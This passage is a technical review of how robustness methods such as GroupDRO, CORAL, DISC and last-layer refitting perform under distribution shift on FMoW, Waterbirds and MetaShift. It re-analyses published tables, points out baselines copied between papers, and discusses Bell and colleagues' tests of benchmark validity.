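| Method | Average | Worst region |
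|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.0 ± 0.6% | 32.3 ± 1.3% |
| GroupDRO | 52.1 ± 0.5% | 30.8 ± 0.8% |
| CORAL | 50.5 ± 0.4% | 31.7 ± 1.2% |
| IRM | 50.8 ± 0.1% | 30.0 ± 1.4% |

ERM has the highest mean in both columns, though its lead over CORAL on the worst region is only half a standard deviation. For both CORAL and IRM, the best setting found was the smallest penalty in the search, which suggests that stronger penalties hurt performance.

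These results don't show whether the methods can help a neglected region, because Koh and colleagues used years as the training groups. GroupDRO therefore tried to lower the loss of the worst year. If year t has weight q_t and Africa supplies a share s_t of that year's images, Africa's total weight in the objective is

$$\sum_t q_t\, s_t$$

Africa's weight is a weighted average of its yearly shares, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If Africa supplied 2% of the images in every year, its weight would stay at 2% however GroupDRO weighted the years. Training on years might still help a model cope with later images in general, but here it didn't raise average accuracy either. *Chaos Is a LADDER*, a recent paper, also trains on 11 separate years and uses regions only for scoring.

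Izmailov and colleagues did use regions as the training groups, and the results were hardly better. With a ResNet-50, ERM reached 31.4 ± 0.7% on the worst region and upweighting reached 31.2 ± 0.1%. GroupDRO reached 30.2% at the end of training and 33.1% when they stopped it at its best validation score. So the choice of groups can't be the only reason GroupDRO helps so little.

A more likely reason is that Africa's low accuracy barely shows in the training period. GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with high training losses, but in the results of Koh and colleagues, Europe and Asia were the least accurate regions before 2013. If training losses follow the same pattern, GroupDRO would not raise Africa's weight above an equal share. Upweighting raises Africa from 2% to 20% of the training mixture, but only by repeating the same 1,582 old images.

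### Pretraining matters more than the method

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) varied both the network's pretraining and the training method in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*. They used seven pretrained networks, all either ResNet-50s or vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. Some were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million images, and others on ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million. They then trained each network further with each of five methods. Across five datasets, they trained 1,330 models, including 175 for FMoW, with five runs for each combination of network and method. The paper describes the regions as FMoW's groups, so the methods that need groups presumably used regions, not years.

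One of the five methods was GroupMix, a version of mixup that takes account of group size. It blends two images as usual but multiplies each image's part of the label by a weight g:

$$y_{\mathrm{mix}}=g_i\lambda y_i+g_j(1-\lambda)y_j,\qquad g_k=\frac{e^{C/\sqrt{n_k}}}{\sum_m e^{C/\sqrt{n_m}}}$$

Here n_k is the number of training images in image k's group, and the sum runs over the groups. Liu, Xu and colleagues tried values of C from 3 to 100 on FMoW. With these values, an African image has between 1.06 and 7.2 times the weight of a European one in the loss, compared with 22 times under full upweighting.

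The table shows each method's mean over the seven networks. The averages in the middle column are calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Method | Average | Worst region |
|---|---|---|
| ERM with standard augmentation | 55.8% | 36.6% |
| Mixup | 57.2% | 37.0% |
| GroupMix | 56.4% | 37.7% |
| GroupDRO | 55.9% | 36.9% |
| CORAL | 54.1% | 37.1% |

The highest worst-region accuracy of any combination was 40.7 ± 1.0%, from CORAL on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k. On the same network, GroupMix scored 2.1 points lower on the worst region (38.6 ± 1.5%) but 2.7 points higher on average (60.1% compared with 57.4%). CORAL led in worst-region accuracy on only three of the seven networks, once by just 0.1 points, and its average accuracy was below GroupMix's on all seven. A lower average is plausible for a method that penalizes differences in features between regions, because some of those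 differences reflect real differences in what is built there.

GroupMix's lead over GroupDRO can also look larger than it is. In a separate comparison with a DenseNet-121, the paper lists 39.0% for GroupMix and 30.8% for GroupDRO. The GroupDRO figure matches the one from WILDS, so it probably comes from training with years as the groups. In the means above, GroupMix leads by only 0.8 points.

Pretraining made a bigger difference than the choice of method. The five methods differ by at most 1.1 points in mean worst-region accuracy, while two ViTs with the same architecture, both pretrained on ImageNet-1k, differ by 4.0 points when averaged over the methods. The one trained on ImageNet's labels reached 35.3%. The other, a masked autoencoder (MAE) trained to reconstruct hidden patches of images without labels, reached 39.3%, about the same as the ViT pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21k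 (38.9%). Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that reconstructing patches suits satellite images because they have many small details and no single dominant object.

The training method mattered much more on Waterbirds. GroupDRO's mean worst-group accuracy there was 88.0%, compared with 82.5% for ERM with standard augmentation, even though this ERM already sampled the groups equally. GroupDRO was best on six of the seven networks and scored highest, 92.6%, with the ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

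### How a stronger network reached 50%

Izmailov and colleagues combined stronger networks with DFR, which refits the last layer on held-out images. They tested 40 combinations of architecture and pretraining on FMoW and 78 on Waterbirds, training each with ordinary ERM before the refit. Their best worst-group accuracies were 50.6% on FMoW and 97.2% on Waterbirds. Both came from ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet-22k (also called ImageNet-21k).

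With a ResNet-50, the refit raised ERM's worst-region accuracy on FMoW from 31.4% to 41.6%. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the small version of ConvNeXt, which was pretrained on a larger dataset, raised it by another 9.0 points. Izmailov and colleagues didn't use the largest versions on FMoW because they required too much compute, so the highest achievable accuracy may be higher.

DFR refits the last layer on validation images from later years than the training set, with equal numbers from each region. Oceania has only 693 validation images, so a balanced set can hold at most 693 from each region, or 3,465 in total. The new layer can learn from these how categories look in more recent images, and the gain does not come mainly from ignoring a spurious feature. Izmailov and colleagues give the same explanation for why DFR improved even their best GroupDRO models on FMoW, which it did on no other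 dataset. They also note that training on the validation images makes the result a non-standard entry for the WILDS leaderboard. The 50.6% is therefore not directly comparable with results from methods that use these images only for model selection.

A different problem with the Waterbirds result is that it exceeds the roughly 93% that a perfect bird classifier would score on the mislabelled test set. A model that scores 97.2% can disagree with at most 36 of the 1,284 waterbird labels. If Izmailov and colleagues used the original labels, as seems likely, their model must have classified at least 51 of the roughly 87 mislabelled landbirds as waterbirds. Strong pretraining makes this easier. ImageNet-22k has separate classes for many of the bird types in Waterbirds, so a network can tell the three mislabelled species apart and the refitted layer can learn their wrong labels.

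Waterbirds is also a poor measure of what a network learns from training on it. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k reached 88.2% when Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a new last layer on Waterbirds. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting that layer raised this to 92.9%. For a large ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. The paper concludes that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning. On FMoW, by contrast, training on the satellite images improved the features of every network in the study.

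Average and worst-region accuracy also rose together on FMoW, roughly along a straight line across networks. On Waterbirds, many networks scored around 20% on the worst group before the refit, whatever their average accuracy. A developer who wants a better FMoW model can therefore start with one that does well on average, but this is unreliable for ordinary training on Waterbirds.

Izmailov and colleagues found that mixup made the learned features worse. Worst-region accuracy after the refit was 30%, compared with 42% without augmentation, perhaps because blending such detailed images makes them too hard to learn from. Liu, Xu and colleagues found a small benefit from mixup. Their study used different networks and training settings and did not refit the last layer, so it is unclear from these two results whether mixup helps on FMoW.

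### Vision-language models

Recent work often starts from CLIP, which was trained on a much wider range of images than ImageNet contains. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that, without adaptation, CLIP's accuracy is notably low on the WILDS image datasets, which include FMoW's satellite images. The paper's method leaves CLIP's own parameters unchanged and adapts the model to each test domain with a few unlabelled images.

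VDPG, an earlier method of this type, reached 46.4% accuracy on FMoW's worst region and 61.9% on average, apparently with the larger of two CLIP networks (ViT-L/14). The new method adds 0.3 points on the worst region, for about 46.7%. Its gain is larger with the smaller network (ViT-B/16), where it adds 3.1 points to VDPG's 37.8%. The size of the network affects worst-region accuracy more than the choice between the two methods does.

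In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) train CLIP's image network further while trying to preserve what it learned in its original training. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks CLIP's representation of an image into a small number of active features, such as "ladder" or "red paint". Then, as they train CLIP further, one penalty discourages activating features that the original CLIP did not use for that image, and another discourages changes that the autoencoder's features cannot express.

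In their analysis, ordinary fine-tuning kept only 19% of CLIP's original features. Their method matched or exceeded the best earlier methods on ImageNet and related tests of distribution shift. But a much simpler penalty on the squared change in the representation recovered most of the robustness, so most of the benefit seems to come from staying close to the pretrained model rather than from identifying individual features.

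The next table compares the gains on FMoW from changing the loss with those from pretraining, larger networks and newer images. The changes listed first keep the network and training images the same.

| Change | Worst region before | Worst region after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM to GroupDRO on years, DenseNet-121 | 32.3% | 30.8% | −1.5 |
| ERM to GroupDRO on regions with early stopping, ResNet-50 | 31.4% | 33.1% | +1.7 |
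| ERM with augmentation to CORAL, ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 37.9% | 40.7% | +2.8 |
| Pretraining with labels to MAE, ViT, mean of five methods | 35.3% | 39.3% | +4.0 |
| Smaller to larger CLIP network, VDPG | 37.8% | 46.4% | +8.6 |
| ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt, both with DFR | 41.6% | 50.6% | +9.0 |
| Refitting the last layer on later images, ResNet-50 | 31.4% | 41.6% | +10.2 |
| Replacing half the training images with later ones, DenseNet-121 | 32.3% | 48.6% | +16.3 |

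Across the seven networks in the study by Liu, Xu and colleagues, CORAL's largest gain over ERM was 2.8 points. GroupMix gained 4.2 points on a DenseNet-121, but it changes the images as well as their weights. A stronger network or newer images raised worst-region accuracy by 8 to 16 points, but the table doesn't show the extra computation needed for bigger networks or the labeling needed for newer images.

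Worst-region accuracy has not risen steadily over time. According to Izmailov and colleagues, the WILDS leaderboard already had a worst-region score of 47.6% in 2022, slightly above the frozen CLIP result from 2025. Neither ImageNet nor CLIP's training data was designed for satellite images, and the success of MAE suggests that the kind of pretraining matters as well as its scale. Pretraining on recent satellite images with good coverage of Africa would address the low worst-region accuracy more directly than another change to the loss.

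## Thirteen methods on all three benchmarks

*Discover and Cure*, the 2023 paper that introduced DISC, compares thirteen training methods on MetaShift, Waterbirds and FMoW. It tests every method on all three benchmarks, so its results can help show whether a method that does well on one also does well on the others.

The methods use a ResNet-50 on MetaShift and Waterbirds and a DenseNet-121 on FMoW. The MetaShift test uses images of cats and dogs beside shelves, a context that never occurs in training. Every experiment was run three times, according to the paper.

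IB-IRM adds to IRM a limit on how much information the features carry. V-REx penalizes differences in loss between environments. Fish encourages the gradients from different environments to point in the same direction. DM-ADA combines mixup across domains with adversarial training.

The table gives accuracies in percent, with the paper's margins for the worst group.

| Method | MetaShift, average | MetaShift, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst region |
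|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.9 | 62.1 ± 4.8 | 97.0 | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 53.0 | 32.3 ± 1.3 |
| ERM with augmentation | 75.5 | 65.7 ± 3.3 | 87.4 | 76.4 ± 2.0 | 55.5 | 35.7 ± 0.3 |
| Upweighting | 72.1 | 60.5 ± 3.8 | 96.3 | 76.2 ± 1.4 | 52.5 | 30.7 ± 1.5 |
| IRM | 73.9 | 64.7 ± 2.1 | 87.5 | 75.6 ± 3.1 | 50.8 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |
| IB-IRM | 74.8 | 65.6 ± 1.1 | 88.5 | 76.5 ± 1.2 | 49.5 | 28.4 ± 0.9 |
| V-REx | 72.7 | 60.8 ± 5.5 | 88.0 | 73.6 ± 0.2 | 48.0 | 27.2 ± 0.8 |
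| CORAL | 73.6 | 62.8 ± 2.7 | 90.3 | 79.8 ± 1.8 | 50.5 | 31.7 ± 1.2 |
| Fish | 64.4 | 53.2 ± 4.5 | 85.6 | 64.0 ± 0.3 | 51.8 | 34.6 ± 0.2 |
| GroupDRO | 73.6 | 66.0 ± 3.8 | 91.8 | 90.6 ± 1.1 | 52.1 | 30.8 ± 0.8 |
| JTT | 74.4 | 64.6 ± 2.3 | 93.3 | 86.7 ± 1.5 | 52.5 | 33.4 ± 0.9 |
| DM-ADA | 74.0 | 65.7 ± 1.4 | 76.4 | 53.0 ± 1.3 | 51.6 | 34.2 ± 0.8 |
| LISA | 70.0 | 59.8 ± 2.3 | 91.8 | 88.5 ± 0.8 | 52.8 | 35.5 ± 0.7 |
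| DISC | 75.5 | 73.5 ± 1.4 | 93.8 | 88.7 ± 0.4 | 53.9 | 36.1 ± 1.8 |

DISC has the highest worst-group accuracy on MetaShift and FMoW and the second highest on Waterbirds. No other method is in the top three on every benchmark. GroupDRO is first on Waterbirds and second on MetaShift but ninth on FMoW, 1.5 points below ERM. LISA is third on Waterbirds and FMoW but second to last on MetaShift.

### How much DISC adds to simpler methods

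On Waterbirds, DISC also upweights the small groups, so upweighting alone is the right baseline for it. *Discover and Cure* lists upweighting at 76.2% worst-group accuracy, 12.5 points below DISC. But *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* lists it at 88.0%, the figure Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019. That is only 0.7 points below DISC, and upweighting's average accuracy is higher (95.1% compared with 93.8%). Well-tuned upweighting may therefore account for nearly all of DISC's result. A version of DISC that blended in randomly chosen concepts reached 85.9%, below the 88.0% for upweighting.

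DISC also has only a small lead on FMoW over a simple alternative, ERM with augmentation. Its worst-region accuracy is 0.4 points higher than that method's and 3.8 points higher than plain ERM's. *Discover and Cure* describes DISC as the best method on FMoW for both measures, but in its table ERM with augmentation has an average accuracy 1.6 points higher than DISC's.

The largest lead is on MetaShift, where DISC beats GroupDRO, the next best method, by 7.5 points. The test set there has 201 cats and 259 dogs, all beside shelves, so average accuracy depends on only two numbers:

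$$\mathrm{Average}=0.437\,\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{cat}}+0.563\,\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{dog}}$$

Dogs are probably the worse class, because the training dogs appear with benches and bikes and the training cats with indoor furniture. If dogs were the worse class in every run, the published averages give the accuracy on cats:

| Method | Dogs (worst group) | Cats (calculated) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
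| ERM | 62.1% | 86.8% | 72.9% |
| ERM with augmentation | 65.7% | 88.1% | 75.5% |
| DISC | 73.5% | 78.1% | 75.5% |

On this assumption, DISC gains 11.4 points on dogs and loses almost 9 on cats compared with ERM. It makes as many mistakes overall as ERM with augmentation, but they are split more evenly between the two animals. These figures are consistent with DISC relying less on the furniture, as intended, but also with it simply predicting "dog" more often.

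### Where average accuracy rises too

Augmentation improves both measures over plain ERM on two of the three benchmarks. Average accuracy rises by 2.6 points on MetaShift and 2.5 on FMoW, and worst-group accuracy rises by 3.6 points on MetaShift and 3.4 on FMoW. This fits the paper's explanation that augmentation reduces overfitting, which should help with both common and rare images.

On MetaShift, eight methods do better than ERM on both average and worst-group accuracy, and the other four do worse on both. The two measures are more likely to agree here because there are few groups, and the worst one is about half of the test set.

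Results are more mixed on FMoW, where only augmentation and DISC improve on ERM in both average and worst-region accuracy. Six methods, including GroupDRO, IRM and CORAL, do worse than ERM on both. JTT, LISA, Fish and DM-ADA raise worst-region accuracy but lower average accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points.

On Waterbirds, all twelve alternatives have lower average accuracy than ERM, and all except DM-ADA have higher worst-group accuracy. JTT, for example, gains 23.0 points in worst-group accuracy and loses 3.7 points in average accuracy.

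Some of the larger drops in average accuracy on Waterbirds are probably not real, because the column seems to mix two kinds of average. ERM's 97.0% is an adjusted average, but the 87.4% for augmentation is probably test-weighted, since cropping and mirroring are unlikely to lower accuracy on the training mixture by 9.6 points. The averages for IRM and some other methods may also be test-weighted.

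### Whether the benchmarks rank the methods alike

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if both benchmarks put the methods in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. For n methods, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here d_i is the difference between a method's two ranks. LISA, for instance, is twelfth on MetaShift and third on Waterbirds, so it contributes 9² = 81 to the sum. The table gives the correlations between the worst-group scores, calculated with and without DISC.

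| Benchmarks | All thirteen methods | Without DISC |
|---|---|---|
| MetaShift and Waterbirds | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Waterbirds and FMoW | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| MetaShift and FMoW | 0.16 | −0.07 |

The methods' rankings agree only weakly across the three benchmarks, and much of that agreement comes from DISC. Without DISC, a method's rank on Waterbirds or MetaShift barely predicts its rank on FMoW.

Thirteen methods are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The highest of the three is 0.35, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.8. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with near-perfect agreement, but they are too imprecise to distinguish weak agreement from none. The interval may also be too narrow, because it is calculated as if the methods were independent, and IRM, IB-IRM and V-REx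 are closely related. Random variation between training runs also tends to lower the correlation, even if the methods' true ranking is the same on all three benchmarks.

Removing DM-ADA, which shares third place on MetaShift and comes last on Waterbirds, raises the correlation between those two benchmarks from 0.35 to 0.54. The correlation also depends on which published figures are used. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* reports 88.0% for upweighting and 89.2% for LISA on Waterbirds, compared with 76.2% and 88.5% in the later paper. Using the two earlier figures in the table lowers the correlation to 0.18 and moves DISC from second place to third.

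Average accuracy on the same benchmark is a better guide to a method's worst-group accuracy. The rank correlation between the two is 0.86 on MetaShift, 0.77 on FMoW and 0.42 on Waterbirds, although the mixed averages make the Waterbirds figure unreliable. A method's average accuracy on FMoW is therefore a better guide to its worst-group accuracy there than its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is.

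### Baselines that pass from paper to paper

Many of the results in the 2023 table match results published earlier. On FMoW, both means for nine of the thirteen methods match those in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022). On Waterbirds, both means for eight methods match that paper's, and JTT's match those that Liu and colleagues published in 2021. All but two of the margins shared with the 2022 paper also agree after rounding, so the 2023 paper most likely reused these results. If so, at most eight of the 26 results on these two benchmarks come from new experiments.

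Han, Liang and colleagues (2023) also report these figures in *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift*, where they propose a form of mixup that gives pictures from small groups more weight in the loss. They state that they took most of their comparison results from earlier papers or the WILDS leaderboard.

In the 2026 SAGE paper, Luo and colleagues list the same MetaShift result for JTT as *Discover and Cure*, with the same mean and margin for both average and worst-group accuracy. They probably took the *Discover and Cure* result from the DaC paper, the source of their MetaShift baselines.

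The table compares worst-group accuracies in the four papers, in percent. A dash means that the paper has no matching result.

| Method and benchmark | *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* | *Discover and Cure* | Han and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Waterbirds | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 73.2 ± 4.2 |
| IRM, Waterbirds | 75.6 ± 3.1 | 75.6 ± 3.1 | 75.6 ± 3.1 | – |
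| CORAL, Waterbirds | 79.8 ± 1.8 | 79.8 ± 1.8 | 79.8 ± 1.8 | – |
| Fish, Waterbirds | 64.0 ± 0.3 | 64.0 ± 0.3 | 64.0 ± 0.3 | – |
| Upweighting, Waterbirds | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 76.2 ± 1.4 | – | – |
| LISA, Waterbirds | 89.2 ± 0.6 | 88.5 ± 0.8 | 89.2 ± 0.6 | – |
| IRM, FMoW | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | – |
| CORAL, FMoW | 31.7 ± 1.2 | 31.7 ± 1.2 | 31.7 ± 1.2 | – |
| Fish, FMoW | 34.6 ± 0.2 | 34.6 ± 0.2 | 34.6 ± 0.2 | – |
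| ERM, MetaShift | 52.1 ± 0.4 | 62.1 ± 4.8 | – | 64.2 ± 3.3 |
| JTT, MetaShift | – | 64.6 ± 2.3 | – | 64.6 ± 2.3 |

Reusing published results saves computation and avoids careless reruns of competing methods. But a reader who sees CORAL at 79.8% in three papers may think three experiments agreed, when there was probably only one.

GroupDRO's result on FMoW shows how this can mislead. *Discover and Cure* reports that GroupDRO scores close to or below ERM there, and says this agrees with the findings of Koh and colleagues. But its figures for both methods are identical to those Koh and colleagues published, so they are not independent support. They also come from the experiment in which GroupDRO balanced years rather than regions.

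Reused results can also distort a method's gain over ERM. In the 2023 table, JTT beats ERM on MetaShift by 2.5 points in worst-group accuracy and 1.5 in average accuracy. Luo and colleagues compare the same JTT result with their own ERM model, which has an average accuracy of 77.4%. Against that model, JTT leads by only 0.4 points in worst-group accuracy and trails by 3.0 in average accuracy.

DISC's gain over ERM on Waterbirds shrinks in the same way, from 25.0 points in its own paper to 15.5 in the table of Luo and colleagues. They also list DISC as using no group labels, although it used them for upweighting on this benchmark. This understates SAGE's lead among methods that use no group labels. SAGE is 0.8 points ahead of DISC but 3.1 ahead of MaskTune, the next best method.

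The MetaShift results in the 2023 table appear to come from new experiments, not from figures copied from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*. That earlier paper tested on 235 cats and 306 dogs beside shelves, the same numbers as in the later validation and test sets combined. At the same distance between training and test contexts, LISA beat ERM by 2.1 points in the earlier paper, which introduced LISA. It lost to ERM by 2.3 points in the later one, so repeating an experiment can reverse a ranking.

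### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, also found that methods rank differently on different benchmarks. They correlated Yang and colleagues' published worst-group accuracies between benchmarks. The correlation was only mildly positive between Waterbirds and CelebA, and negative between Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied contexts. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

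Scores had a standard deviation of 6.2 points between methods on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++, so the disagreement did not arise because one of the benchmarks had become too easy to separate the methods. Bell and colleagues report similar disagreement within WILDS, but those correlations are even less certain than ones based on thirteen methods, because Koh and colleagues had compared only four there.

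A common response is to average a method's scores over all benchmarks. Bell and colleagues object that benchmarks may measure different things, some of which have little to do with spurious correlations. They propose three tests that a benchmark should pass:

- **ERM failure.** An ERM model should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy between groups.
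- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between methods.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

The third test needs a definition of similarity. Similarity could be defined by the strength of the link between the label and the spurious feature in the training data. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* measures this link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, and reports 0.87 for Waterbirds and 0.11 for FMoW. But a strong link does no harm if the network cannot use the feature. Bell and colleagues give the example of a network that sees only shades of grey and so cannot use the colours in Colored MNIST.

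They therefore define a statistic K that depends on the network as well as the data:

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,M_{\mathrm{RW}})}{P(Y\mid X,M_{\mathrm{ERM}})}$$

X and Y are the images and labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is an ordinary ERM model. M_RW is the same network after reweighting (upweighting through the loss). K is large if reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable.

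As an invented example, suppose the worst group has one image, a waterbird on land. If the reweighted model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.8 and the ERM model gives it 0.2, K is log 4, or about 1.39. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, K is about 0.18. As the formula is written, K would grow with the number of images, so the published values are presumably averages per image.

Bell and colleagues checked K on altered versions of Waterbirds. K rose as they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey. Using GroupDRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values. They also built two new datasets as controls. Citybirds replaces the land and water in Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes. Animals vs. Plants takes its pictures from Asia and Europe. The continent is not a useful cue because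 it is too hard for a network to recognise.

Agreement between two benchmarks should fall as the difference in their K grows, and a benchmark's convergent validity score is the steepness of that fall. The table gives results for two of the standard benchmarks and the two controls.

| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity | Best method, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
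| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | LISA, 87.0% |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | Reweighting, 90.5% |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | Resampling, 80.0% |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | GroupDRO, 91.8% |

Waterbirds passes all three tests and ties with Citybirds for the highest convergent validity in the study. Citybirds is nearly a copy of Waterbirds, so agreement between the two may have raised Waterbirds' score. LISA is the best method on Waterbirds here, but DFR was best in Yang and colleagues' results, so the best method can differ even between two studies that follow the same procedure.

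Bell and colleagues keep MetaShift among the valid benchmarks, but it is a weaker case because its K is slightly below that of Animals vs. Plants, a dataset built to have no usable spurious cue, and its discriminative power is about the same. They used the indoor/outdoor version, whose rare groups are much larger than those of Waterbirds. The difference in K between Waterbirds and MetaShift would help explain why methods rank differently on the two.

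The value of K for MetaShift does not carry over to the version with shelves. K relies on reweighting to discourage the network from using the spurious cue, but reweighting cannot do this in that version. K would probably be close to zero there, even though the spurious correlation is as strong as it can be. In the 2023 table, upweighting does no better than ERM on that version (60.5% compared with 62.1%). A low K can therefore mean either that the spurious correlation does little harm or that reweighting cannot remove it.

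### Choosing a method from the most similar benchmark

Based on these results, Bell and colleagues advise anyone with a new dataset to calculate its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that does best on that benchmark.

They tested the advice by treating each benchmark in turn as the new dataset. They added Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects grouped by world region. For comparison, they also chose the method with the best average score over all benchmarks (GroupDRO) and the one with the best average over the valid benchmarks (resampling, which upweights small groups by drawing them more often). The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracies. The last row is calculated from the eight datasets for which the paper gives all three results.

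| New dataset | GroupDRO | Resampling | Best method on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% (reweighting, from Citybirds) |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% (LISA, from Colored MNIST) |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% (focal loss, from NICO++) |
| Mean of eight datasets | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

Leaving out the invalid benchmarks helped on six of nine datasets, where resampling beat GroupDRO. The evidence for using the closest benchmark is weaker. Bell and colleagues report that it gave the best result on five of eight datasets, but one of these, NICO++, is a tie because both approaches led to resampling. The gains are also small, while the loss on MetaShift is 7.7 points compared with resampling. Resampling has the higher mean over the eight datasets only because of MetaShift. It may also have had a slight advantage, since the average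 used to choose it seems to have included the dataset under test.

The failure on MetaShift shows that the closest benchmark may not be very close. Colored MNIST is the closest to MetaShift, but its K is 0.80, far above MetaShift's 0.18. NICO++, at −0.47, is almost as near, and its best method is focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently. A small change in K could therefore change the recommendation. Even a matching K doesn't guarantee the same winner. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the same K to two decimal places, but LISA, which won on Waterbirds, did slightly worse than GroupDRO on Citybirds (88.5% compared with 89.5%).

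The advice also requires group labels, because a developer needs them to calculate K, and noisy labels make K less reliable. K values from different kinds of network are not comparable, so Bell and colleagues could not match CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, with any image benchmark. Their tests use standard deviations, which a few unusual methods can inflate. They recommend judging a benchmark on several kinds of evidence.

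Dollar Street may be the more useful guide for data like FMoW. Its K is low, and Bell and colleagues ask whether methods designed for spurious correlations are a sensible way to reduce accuracy gaps between parts of the world. They did not calculate K for FMoW, but it is probably low too, because upweighting the regions barely changed worst-region accuracy in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments. If so, choosing a method for FMoW by its success on Waterbirds would go against Bell and colleagues' advice. The weak correlation in the 2023 table is another reason not to choose that way.

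## Twenty methods tuned in the same way

Many of the scores compared so far come from papers that copied baselines from one another, although different teams had tuned those baselines differently. Yang and colleagues ran all 20 methods in their comparison themselves, on 12 datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text, including Waterbirds and MetaShift but not FMoW. They trained more than 10,000 models.

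Yang and colleagues ran 16 trials with randomly drawn hyperparameters for each method on each dataset. They then reran the setting with the best validation score with three seeds. Giving every method the same number of trials matters because the best of many trials tends to score higher than the best of a few. If researchers try 50 settings for their own method and five for ERM, their method can score higher even when the two are equally good.

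Sixteen trials still cover some methods more thinly than others. ERM has two hyperparameters in the published search for image networks, the learning rate and the batch size. JTT adds the length of its first stage and its upweighting factor. Suppose a good result requires every hyperparameter to fall in the best third of its range. With h hyperparameters, the chance that at least one of k random trials succeeds is

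$$1-\left(1-3^{-h}\right)^{k}$$

For 16 trials, that is 85% for ERM and 18% for JTT. If the search range includes good settings, a method that is hard to tune arguably deserves a lower score, since its users will face the same difficulty. But no number of trials can find a good setting outside that range, and this matters a great deal on Waterbirds.

### Waterbirds with and without group labels

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent, for some of the methods. "Reweighting" means upweighting through the loss. IRM has only one score because it needs group labels in training.

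| Method | No group labels | Validation labels only | Training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 69.1 ± 4.7 |
| JTT | 71.2 ± 0.5 | 71.0 ± 0.5 | 72.0 ± 0.3 |
| Reweighting | 71.9 ± 0.6 | 72.5 ± 0.3 | 86.9 ± 0.7 |
| GroupDRO | 73.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 0.4 | 78.6 ± 1.0 |
| IRM | – | – | 74.5 ± 1.5 |
| Mixup | 77.5 ± 0.7 | 78.2 ± 0.4 | 78.2 ± 0.4 |
| LISA | 77.5 ± 0.7 | 78.2 ± 0.4 | 88.7 ± 0.6 |
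| DFR | 89.0 ± 0.2 | 89.0 ± 0.2 | 91.0 ± 0.3 |

Without group labels on the training set, several of these methods work differently from what their names suggest. GroupDRO has only the class labels, waterbird and landbird, so it uses the two classes as its groups. Giving both classes equal weight raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to only 2.5% of the training mixture and leaves 95% of the birds in each class on their usual background, so the spurious correlation is almost unchanged.

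LISA needs background labels to pair a waterbird on land with one on water. Without them it reduces to mixup, and the two methods have identical scores on all 12 datasets. The 77.5% in the first column is therefore a mixup result and doesn't show how well LISA performs when it has those labels.

Group labels on the training set add 14.4 points for reweighting, 10.5 for LISA and 5.5 for GroupDRO, compared with having them on the validation set only. This comparison is flawed because Yang and colleagues selected the models in the last column by their worst-group accuracy on the test set, to estimate the best each method could do. Selecting models this way probably explains little of the gains, since methods that ignore group labels in training, such as ERM, mixup and JTT, improved by at most one point under the same rule.

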